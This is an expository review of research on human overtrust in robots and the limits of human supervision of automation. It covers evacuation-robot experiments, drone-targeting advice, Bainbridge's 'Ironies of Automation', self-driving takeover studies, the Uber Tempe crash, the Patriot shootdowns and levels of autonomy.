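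The researchers randomly assigned one of four messages to each of about 60 people. They compared these groups with one from an earlier experiment in which the robot gave no message.

| The robot's message | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
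| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Without a message, 78% of people followed the crowd. When the robot claimed to know the closest exit, almost as many people followed it as followed the crowd, despite its earlier mistakes.

The researchers wanted to know whether an empty reason would work as well as a real one. "Because I am a robot" is phrased as an explanation but tells the evacuee nothing new. The paper's abstract states that people are more likely to follow a robot that gives an explanation, even an uninformative one. The data support this only weakly, because the differences between 12%, 22% and 25% were not statistically significant, according to the paper's conclusion. Only the last two messages clearly led more people to follow the robot than silence did.

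Those two messages also deserve some suspicion. The robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's, so the most persuasive message gave people a poor reason to choose it. Participants were persuaded by a claim that would have been relevant if true, but they had no way to check it, and a robot with a bad map could make the same claim as easily as one with a good map.

A second experiment, with 120 people, compared the short claim about the closest exit with a long message about the emergency, the robot's training and its camera. About as many people followed the robot after the long message (39%) as after the short one (42%), but they took 7.5 seconds longer to get out. A full explanation from a robot therefore has little benefit in a fire.

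### Advice about whom to kill

In an evacuation, people who follow a robot that is wrong put themselves at risk. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examined advice that could kill someone else. In the first experiment, the researchers reminded 135 participants that mistakes could kill children, then had them play the operator of an armed drone.

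In each of 12 trials, eight greyscale pictures appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, gave its opinion. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

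The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, whether the participant was right or wrong. When it agreed, participants almost always kept their answer. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and changed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

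Participants kept some of their own judgement. If their first answers were right equally often in the trials where the robot disagreed, these figures imply that they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They were also less likely to reverse a decision to spare people than a decision to attack. Those who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at 66 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

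The robot's physical presence made no difference. The second experiment compared virtual robots that varied in how humanlike they looked and behaved, and participants trusted the most humanlike one modestly more than the least humanlike. When a robot disagreed with them, participants again usually reversed their decisions and did substantially worse as a result.

This was not clearly irrational. The robot described itself as fallible but programmed to process imagery, and participants never learned who had been right. Suppose a participant who is right 72% of the time believes that the robot judges independently and is right 80% of the time. When the two disagree, the robot's chance of being right is (0.8 × 0.28)/(0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.72), or about 61%, so switching makes sense. Participants could have suspected the robot only from how often it disagreed with them, which was about six times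 in 12 trials. An 80% accurate robot would have disagreed four or five times, and that difference would be hard to notice.

The participants therefore trusted a machine that answered at random too much, but their mistake may have been more in overestimating its accuracy than in how they reasoned from that estimate. Holbrook and colleagues found some support for this, since people who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often. If this explanation is correct, telling operators how often the machine is right would help more than telling them to think harder about each case. The experiment did not model how armed forces identify targets, and trained operators with more information might behave differently.

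### A robot at a locked door

People in all these experiments knew they were taking part in research. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues avoided this in *Piggybacking Robots* (2017) by placing a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard student residences. A hidden operator steered it and made it ask passers-by, "Would you let me in?" The doors had signs against letting strangers in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email warning about thieves who entered this way.

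Three of 16 people who were alone let the robot in, compared with ten of 14 groups. When the robot carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. Almost everyone who met the robot with cookies said, when asked, that it was delivering them, whereas many who met it without cookies couldn't tell what it was for.

The 72 trials included some where the robot asked to be let out. In 15 of the 72, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb. People helped it anyway in 13 of those 15 trials (87%), compared with 51% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The count includes worries that people mentioned only in the interview afterwards, when asked directly about their concerns, so some may not have thought of a bomb while holding the door.

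Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which is too broad a use of the word. One student let the robot in so that she could share a video of it. Others may have assumed that security staff would deal with any danger, as the researchers suggest. People also hold doors for other people, so the Harvard result may reflect that habit as much as trust in robots. In a 1999 American test that Booth and colleagues cite, undercover agents followed employees into restricted airport areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

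The study is more useful as evidence that appearances affect how people treat a robot. People who were alone were four times as likely to help the robot when it carried a box of cookies, which gave it an apparent reason to be there. According to Booth and colleagues, several Georgia Tech participants similarly said that the illuminated "Emergency Guide Robot" sign had made their robot seem legitimate.

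### Did they think the fire was real?

The Georgia Tech researchers considered several explanations other than overtrust. The participants may have known that they were not in real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. They were also mostly students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

The first explanation is plausible. Wagner's slides show that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. Someone who thinks the smoke is fake loses nothing by following a robot to the wrong exit. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) notes that people have a fight-or-flight response only if they believe they may be in danger, and that staging an emergency convincing enough to trigger that response requires great care.

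It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes people in emergencies as tense, confused and pliable, and likely to react to a robot without considering its performance. That would make them follow a bad robot more readily than the volunteers did. But frightened people could also go straight back to the door they know. Wagner argues that researchers cannot assume laboratory results hold in a real emergency.

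Politeness and a sense of duty to the experiment are easier to test. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment designed to test them. The participant first explores a university building, where the robot tells them they may go anywhere, and leads the robot out by any exit they like. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. The robot then suggests places to hide and tries to lead the participant towards the gunman, away from nearby exits that other characters have used to escape. In a comparison group, the robot announces that it is powering down, which shows what people do without its advice.

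Someone who follows the robot under these conditions is very unlikely to think the experiment requires it. Holbrook and colleagues wrote that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier studies with real robots, but their paper mainly describes the method and does not report how many followed the robot. The Harvard passers-by did not know about the experiment, so they could not have been trying to complete it, but they could have acted out of politeness.

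Participants in the Harvard student sample were 21 years old on average. Participants in the on-screen crowd experiment averaged 37 and followed the robot much less often, but they also saw a crowd and faced no physical smoke, so the difference may have nothing to do with age.

### Was it sensible to follow?

The strongest objection to the overtrust reading is that following the robot was reasonable. The way back led into a smoke-filled hallway. The robot was labelled as an emergency guide, pointed somewhere else, and could have had information about where the fire was. Its earlier detour had wasted a little time but ended at the right room. Every participant in the main study had a robot, so the result also does not show how many would have avoided the hallway without one.

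A person who ignores the robot has to rely on something else, which may also be wrong. Wagner notes that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, loudspeaker announcements told people to return to their desks. Exit signs can be confusing, and the exits they point to may be blocked or overcrowded. Someone who knows little about an emergency may do well to follow a guide that is usually right, even if it has made mistakes.

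This argument works for the main study but not for the dark room, where participants could see that the robot was pointing to a dead end. Anyone who went in trusted the robot more than their own eyes. Only two people did, so the clearest evidence of overtrust in an emergency comes from the smallest sample. In the main study, the case for overtrust depends on how strongly the robot's earlier mistakes suggested that it was unreliable, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

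### Moral advice from a robot

A robot may also advise people on what they ought to do, where it has no advantage such as a better map or camera. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

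The cadets then faced an invented war in which they had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Saving all the civilians would kill about 6 million soldiers, while saving all the soldiers would kill about 4 million civilians. After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. They chose again and explained their reasons. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, even if more soldiers died, and the cadets chose a third time.

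After the first advice, 30 cadets changed their answer and 32 did not, which is some evidence of resistance. The median answer moved from sacrificing most of the soldiers to a balance between soldiers and civilians, well short of what the adviser had recommended. The cadets resisted the robot and the human adviser about equally, as 49% of those advised by the robot changed their answer, compared with 48% of those advised by the human.

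Of the 30 people who had changed their answer once, 28 changed it again after receiving the opposite advice, and 16 ended with their original answer. The advice evidently influenced them, but for many its effect did not last beyond the next recommendation. Some might have changed their answers simply because they had to answer the same question three times, and there was no comparison group without advice to rule this out.

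The 48% is not directly comparable with the 58.3% in the drone experiment because cadets could change their answer by one step on a five-step scale, while drone operators had to switch to the opposite answer. The cadets also had to explain their choices, which may have encouraged them to think about the advice before accepting it, an opportunity that an evacuee in a smoky corridor won't have.

### What favours following and what favours refusal

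Someone trying to leave a building in an emergency is most likely to follow a robot if they are alone, unsure of the way out, and can see from its markings that it belongs to the fire service. They will probably follow it even if they saw it take a wrong turn a minute earlier. They should also be more likely to follow if the robot goes with them. Wagner describes a virtual experiment in which significantly more people followed a robot that led them all the way to the exit than followed a series of robots that each pointed to the next.

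A person in danger is more likely to refuse to follow a robot if people nearby are running the other way, if they know the building well, or if the robot is heading for a door that is obviously blocked. The effect of other people is the least certain of these. In the on-screen experiment, a crowd drew most people away from the robot, and Wagner cites another group's test in which a physical robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees. At Harvard, though, groups were more willing than individuals to do what the robot asked. Other people may weaken a robot's influence when they are already moving somewhere else, but strengthen it when they are still deciding what to do.

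Refusal of this kind protects people only from mistakes they can see. Wagner warns that a robot with an out-of-date map could lead evacuees to an exit that no longer exists. The corridor would look like any other, and by the time they reached the wall at the end, they would have too little time to go back.

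## What happens to a person who only watches the robot work?

Unlike the man following the stairwell robot, the firefighter outside can check its map. Designers often count on a supervisor like her to catch mistakes that an evacuee cannot see. But someone who only watches the robot work may become worse at both noticing its mistakes and correcting them.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where a computer keeps a process steady and an operator watches from a control room, but took some examples from aircraft cockpits.

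An engineer who thinks people are slow and unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operator then has to watch the automated work and do whatever the engineer could not automate. This usually includes handling emergencies, because nobody can write complete instructions for events they have not foreseen.

When an operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than on an ordinary day. Automation instead leaves them out of practice and unaware of what the process has been doing, and they have to correct their own clumsy actions as well as the original fault.

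Monitoring has a similar problem. A company installs a computer because it controls the process better than a person can, then asks a person to check that it does. If the computer uses more information than the operator can take in, and uses it faster, the operator cannot check each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She also concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may need the most spending on operator training.

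Bainbridge's argument is a chain of reasoning supported by scattered studies, not an experiment. It matters most for machines that are hard to stop safely, because a person may have to take over while the machine is still moving. She notes that a machine can shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air cannot. A robot in an empty corridor can usually stop and wait, but a car on a motorway or a robot carrying a wounded soldier under enemy drones cannot stop as safely.

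### Vigilance, complacency, awareness and skill

Bainbridge describes several kinds of loss with different causes. One is the loss of vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention when very little happens. Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot do this effectively for more than about half an hour. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Half an hour is not an exact limit for every job. A robot's camera picture changes all the time, unlike a steady dial, but the detail that matters may still appear only rarely.

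Complacency is checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. A complacent person has turned to something else, unlike someone whose vigilance fails while they are still trying to watch. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, summarises research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. A more reliable machine therefore tends to have a less attentive supervisor. Researchers have found this in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

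Complacency can start from a sensible decision. If the basement robot has driven down 50 corridors without trouble, the firefighter has good reason to shift her attention toward the robot on the cluttered stairs. But she can't learn from those 50 corridors how quickly she would notice if the basement robot did get into trouble.

A supervisor can be alert and suspicious and still lack situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening around the robot, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge explains that operators remember the predictions and decisions they have made from raw readings, not the readings themselves, and that this knowledge takes time to build up. In plants run by hand, operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When the link to the basement robot returns, the firefighter sees a door on the left of the picture,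 but she does not know whether the robot has already searched the room behind it.

Automation can also hide the start of a failure. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault makes everything look normal until it can no longer compensate. For example, a robot with a slipping track might steer against the slip, so its camera shows a straight drive until the track comes off. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, although people often see gradual failure as a virtue.

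Skill fades more slowly. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators brought a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot the target. She argues that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner, because people lose physical skills they don't use, especially the judgement of when and how strongly to act. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether the process is swinging because of a fault or because of their own actions. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often.

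These studies concern process plants, not robots. They also compare beginners with experts, so they show how much skill helps but not how quickly an individual loses it. Bainbridge's worry about the next generation may be more relevant to robots. The people who monitored the automated plants of her time had learned by running plants by hand, and their successors would not have that experience. Similarly, someone who joins a fire service after its robots have started driving themselves may never have steered one through rubble.

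Skill also matters to people for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. She describes watching without the skill to take over as a boring job that carries a lot of responsibility.

### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, four researchers in Germany and the United States published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a machine as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage or also took over a later one.

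The experiments measured different things, such as the time to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision. The researchers therefore ranked the results within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranking followed the degree of automation. The correlation is +1 if the measure rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step.

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
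|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation improved routine work but made recovery from a breakdown worse. The researchers call this the "lumberjack" effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Recovery got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it, and the other four showed little or no such effect. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

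The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the machine went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, possibly because people who choose each action themselves have to keep track of the situation. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery, and both involved researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. The researchers also looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so the −0.90 is not a reliable estimate, though it does justify more experiments.

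The situation awareness figure has a different weakness. For some experiments, the researchers treated a person's failure to notice the machine's mistakes as a sign of poor awareness, so the figure cannot fully show that poor awareness causes such failures.

One of the 18 experiments was probably a study by Li, Wickens and colleagues, in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm in routine conditions and when something went wrong. Each increase in automation improved routine performance, reduced workload and worsened situation awareness. This is the closest the meta-analysis comes to robots, although such a consistent pattern is easy to get when an experiment compares only a few degrees of automation.

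Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the selection of experiments for the meta-analysis was reasonable, but they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in complex systems. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts. A mine or a burning building may well be complex in this sense. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it will be for a particular robot.

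### Takeover with a warning

A takeover is the moment a person takes back control from the machine. In one driving-simulator experiment, the car warned drivers either five or seven seconds before it reached an obstacle. Drivers in both groups could take over within a couple of seconds. Drivers given five seconds braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots, while those given seven used some of the extra time to decide what to do.

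How quickly a driver touches the controls is therefore a poor measure of a safe takeover. A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know whether there is a car in the next lane. The 10 seconds that Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot allowed its drivers were long by the standard of the simulator but far shorter than the 15 minutes or more Bainbridge's operators spent getting a feel for their plant. A road is simpler than a chemical plant in many ways, and drivers can see most of what matters through the windscreen. A supervisor who has to work out what is inside a building from a robot's camera may need much longer than a driver.

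### Takeover without a warning

A machine can warn the driver only of problems it detects. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes a simulator experiment on how drivers react without a warning. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. When a hazard developed, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and closer to a collision under automation than when driving manually. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent.

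Automation delayed the drivers' response to the hazards but did not seem to delay their first glance at them. The only clear difference in when they first looked was for a pedestrian who turned out not to be a hazard, and the researchers suspect that this result was a fluke.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all from the carmaker Volvo Cars, found a more serious version of this on a test track. In three experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then changed lanes to reveal either a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road.

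Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the drivers had explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. With a group of this size, the true share could plausibly be about 19% to 39%. Victor and colleagues conclude that supervision requires drivers to understand that they need to act, not only to watch the road or hold the wheel.

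*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examined more closely how 76 drivers responded in this kind of test. The automation was staged, as in the Bristol experiment with two small robots, and it did not respond to the object. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change their response. Drivers who crashed were generally later to show surprise, steer and brake, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Drivers with high trust in the automation generally responded later than those with low trust, and only drivers with high trust crashed.

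Inattention alone cannot explain these crashes. The drivers who crashed probably expected the car to react, as it always had during the previous half hour. That experience gave them good evidence that the car could follow another vehicle, but little evidence that it would stop for a bag. They realised too late that it would not. The researchers designed the test to produce this surprise, so the 28% does not estimate how often supervising drivers crash on real roads. It also does not show by itself how many of the same people would have hit the object if they had been driving manually.

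### The crash in Tempe

In Tempe, the supervisor was not looking at the road, and the company had removed other protections that might have prevented the crash. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road where there was no pedestrian crossing. An Uber employee, who was later prosecuted, sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the vehicle's data and video:

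| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle and again predicts no collision |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
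| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and a one-second delay on braking begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and an alert sounds as the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 63 kilometres an hour |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. The software could have predicted her path from her movement, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it didn't predict that she would walk in front of the car until she was already there.

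Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During this second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but she received no alert. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent the crash after that second, the software would only slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. In an emergency, the design therefore relied mainly on the operator noticing the danger without help.

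The operator was not ready to do this. Her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no input from her at that time. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

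She could respond quickly to a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the self-driving system was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, also recreated the crash with a dummy. A standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly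 before hitting it.

About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew from two people to one. Until then, a second employee in the passenger seat had monitored the vehicle's path on a laptop and made notes about unusual events. The company had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Those checks still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber had no safety division and no manager responsible only for the risks of testing on public roads.

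The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and doing too little to prevent complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

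The NTSB describes the operator's long glances at her phone as a typical effect of complacency. This is plausible because she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. But she had put the phone in place before setting off, so she did not simply drift into inattention after a long period of watching that night. The crash is also not evidence of lost skill, because the NTSB ruled out her driving experience as a factor. Her case mainly shows the danger of a design that depends on a supervisor's attention when the company does little to check that she is watching.

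### Can automation still reduce harm?

None of this shows that people would be safer doing all the work themselves. People also make mistakes when they steer, and automation may prevent more mistakes than it causes by leaving a supervisor unprepared. In Tempe, a separate automated system, Volvo's emergency braking, might have saved the woman's life without an attentive driver, but Uber had switched it off.

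Whether a supervised self-driving robot is safer than one steered by hand depends on how often it needs rescuing and how often its supervisor succeeds. Suppose fire crews who steer their robots by hand have 6 serious accidents in every 1,000 searches. Suppose also that a self-driving robot gets into situations it cannot handle in 10 of every 1,000 searches, and its supervisor rescues it in 60% of them. That leaves 4 accidents, so the self-driving robot is safer even though its supervisor fails four times in ten.

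The manufacturer then improves the robot, and the supervisor, who now has even less to do, rescues it only 25% of the times it needs help. If it needs rescuing in 4 of every 1,000 searches, there will be 3 accidents, and the improvement was worth it. If it still needs rescuing in 8, there will be 6, and the fire service is no better off than with manual steering. So the lumberjack effect alone is not enough to decide whether to automate. More automation reduces harm only if the machine's failures become less frequent faster than people get worse at handling them.

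The example assumes every accident is equally bad. An unprepared supervisor might fail to prevent the worst ones, such as a robot hitting a casualty at full speed, while a person steering by hand causes mostly scrapes. A fair comparison has to weight accidents by how much harm they do and include harm to bystanders, who never agreed to rely on the supervisor.

### What to measure

Someone comparing two ways of running a robot should count the harm per mission or per kilometre for the person and the machine together, under matching conditions. If drivers mostly switch automation on when the motorway is clear, a low crash rate may be due more to the clear road than to the automation.

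Accident counts also leave out failures that a person corrected in time. One way to record these is to have the operator mark them, as Uber's operators could do by pressing a button on the car's tablet to flag an event as critical after taking over from the software. But these records miss failures that the operator did not notice and that happened to do no harm. Researchers can stage failures instead, as Victor and colleagues did, but the first is the most informative because the driver will expect the next one.

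Drivers' attention is easier to measure, but Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, while others did not. Some found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of manual driving. Even consistent findings would not settle the question, because 21 of the drivers on Volvo's test track crashed while looking at the object.

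To detect skill loss, a study would have to test the same supervisors' manual steering repeatedly over months or years and compare them with people who had kept steering. For cars, even this could give too favourable a picture at first, because most of today's drivers learned in cars they had to steer themselves, as Bainbridge's operators had learned in plants run by hand. Their ability to take over shows little about how people will cope if they learn in a car that does most of the driving.

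## How can decisions be divided between a person and a robot?

How well a supervisor can step in depends partly on which decisions she kept for herself. The firefighter at the gas leak could approve every turn the basement robot makes, or only approve forcing a door. She could also give it rules before it goes down and hear nothing until it returns. Engineers have used scales to describe these arrangements since the 1970s, and later built robots that can switch between them during a task.

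### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank, who published it in 1978 in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In a shortened version from 2000, they are roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
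| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

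At level 5, a person is "in the loop", meaning the computer acts only if they approve. At level 6, the person is "on the loop" and can veto an action before the computer carries it out. From level 7 to level 9, the computer acts without waiting for anyone, and the levels differ only in what it tells the person.

The scale treats a decision as a single step. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into the four stages that the meta-analysis of 18 experiments later used. A machine can do most of the work at one stage and little at another, as the basement robot does:

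| Stage | The robot | The firefighter |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Measures gas and films the corridor | Glances at the picture |
| Interpreting | Marks its readings on a map and estimates where the leak is | Compares the map with what the caller said |
| Deciding | Picks its path and recommends forcing a door | Chooses which rooms to search and approves or rejects forcing the door |
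| Acting | Drives, and forces the door once she approves | Can stop the robot while the radio link holds |

No single level describes this robot. The stages also affect each other. The firefighter decides about the door using a map the robot drew. If the map puts the leak in the wrong room, she may approve the wrong door, and a record of the search would still show that a person made the decision.

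### What the levels leave out

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main objections to such scales. A one-dimensional scale implies that the person loses whatever control the machine gains. Bradshaw and others argue that a more autonomous machine does not necessarily need less human control, and often creates demanding new work for the people who run it. Shneiderman proposes separate dimensions for automation and human control, so that a machine can have a high level of both. For example, the basement robot could drive itself expertly and still let the firefighter redraw its no-go areas at any moment.

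Levels of autonomy also don't show how much the person and the robot depend on each other. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, tested the effect of this dependence in an on-screen rescue game. Four groups of 20 people searched for injured victims, each person with a software partner. In one group, the player and the partner could each do every job alone. In another, the partner cleared obstacles and the player carried victims. In the third, they could work together to save time, and in the fourth, they had to do every job together. The partner behaved the same way throughout and left the decisions about obstacles and victims to the player, so a scale of autonomy would barely distinguish the four groups.

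Their trust still developed differently. The partner warned of rain three times and was wrong the second time. After the wrong warning, trust fell by 1.13 points on a five-point scale among players who had to work jointly, compared with 0.67 among those who could do everything alone. By the end, only the two groups that worked jointly still trusted the partner significantly less than at the start. Those groups' trust also followed the accuracy of its advice more closely. This was a ten-minute game with three measurements of trust, so little can be inferred about the size of the effect in a real search. But the results suggest that how well people calibrate their trust depends on more than the robot's level of autonomy.

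Despite criticism of levels of autonomy, Reinmund and colleagues still find them useful for understanding how robots vary, provided designers apply them to particular functions rather than the whole robot. Designers who use the scale this way have to decide what happens to each function if the person says nothing. It helps to know this before a robot enters a building, although the scale leaves out most of what makes a person and a robot a good team.

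### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

A person can approve a robot's action beforehand, veto it while the robot is preparing or carrying it out, or set limits before the mission and let the robot act within them.

Approval is the safest of these if doing nothing is harmless, because the robot waits when she is busy. It is also slow. If the robot meets 20 closed doors and each request takes her 15 seconds, she spends five minutes on doors, during which she is not watching the stairwell. A veto requires nothing from her when the robot is right, but it works only if she notices a mistake in time. Limits set in advance need neither her attention nor a radio link, but someone has to foresee the situation.

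These arrangements can be combined. It makes sense for the basement robot to need the firefighter's approval before forcing a door, because that could cause a spark, which can't be undone. It could drive along a corridor unless the firefighter vetoes it. If the link drops while the gas reading is climbing, the firefighter can't approve or veto anything, and the robot has only the limits it was given beforehand. The firefighter might have told it not to force any doors and to turn back if the reading passes a certain value. The rule about turning back still depends on the gas sensor, which is less reliable in thick dust.

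### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire on an operator's command or automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

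A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile because of the way it was flying, and the Tornado did not answer the signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its path was changing.

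This crew formally had more than a veto, because a person decided to fire, but they had little to base a refusal on except the same system's radar track. They had only about a minute, and more time would have helped mainly because the system might have corrected its mistake.

In the F/A-18 case, the division of control was closer to a veto. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a unit whose system was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. When what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile showed up on the screens, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. She apparently did not mean this as an order to fire, but the system fired once the launchers were ready. People can use a veto only if they know that the machine is about to act.

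A veto that lasts seconds therefore lets a person stop a mistake they have already recognised, but rarely gives them time to find out whether there is one. It counts as control only if they also have evidence from outside the machine and know what the machine will do if they stay silent. Holding fire whenever they were unsure would also have put the crews at risk. Patriot units intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war, and a crew that waited too long to fire at a real one could have died. The two shootdowns do not show how often this kind of supervision fails.

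### Driving on Mars

Engineers cannot approve or veto a Mars rover's actions during a drive. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so an engineer who saw a rover heading for a ledge would be too late to stop it. Engineers instead make their decisions in advance by studying pictures of the terrain, choosing points for the rover to pass through and marking areas to avoid. They then send the whole plan at once. The rover finds its own way around rocks between these points. It stops and waits for new instructions if something exceeds a limit, for example if it tilts too far.

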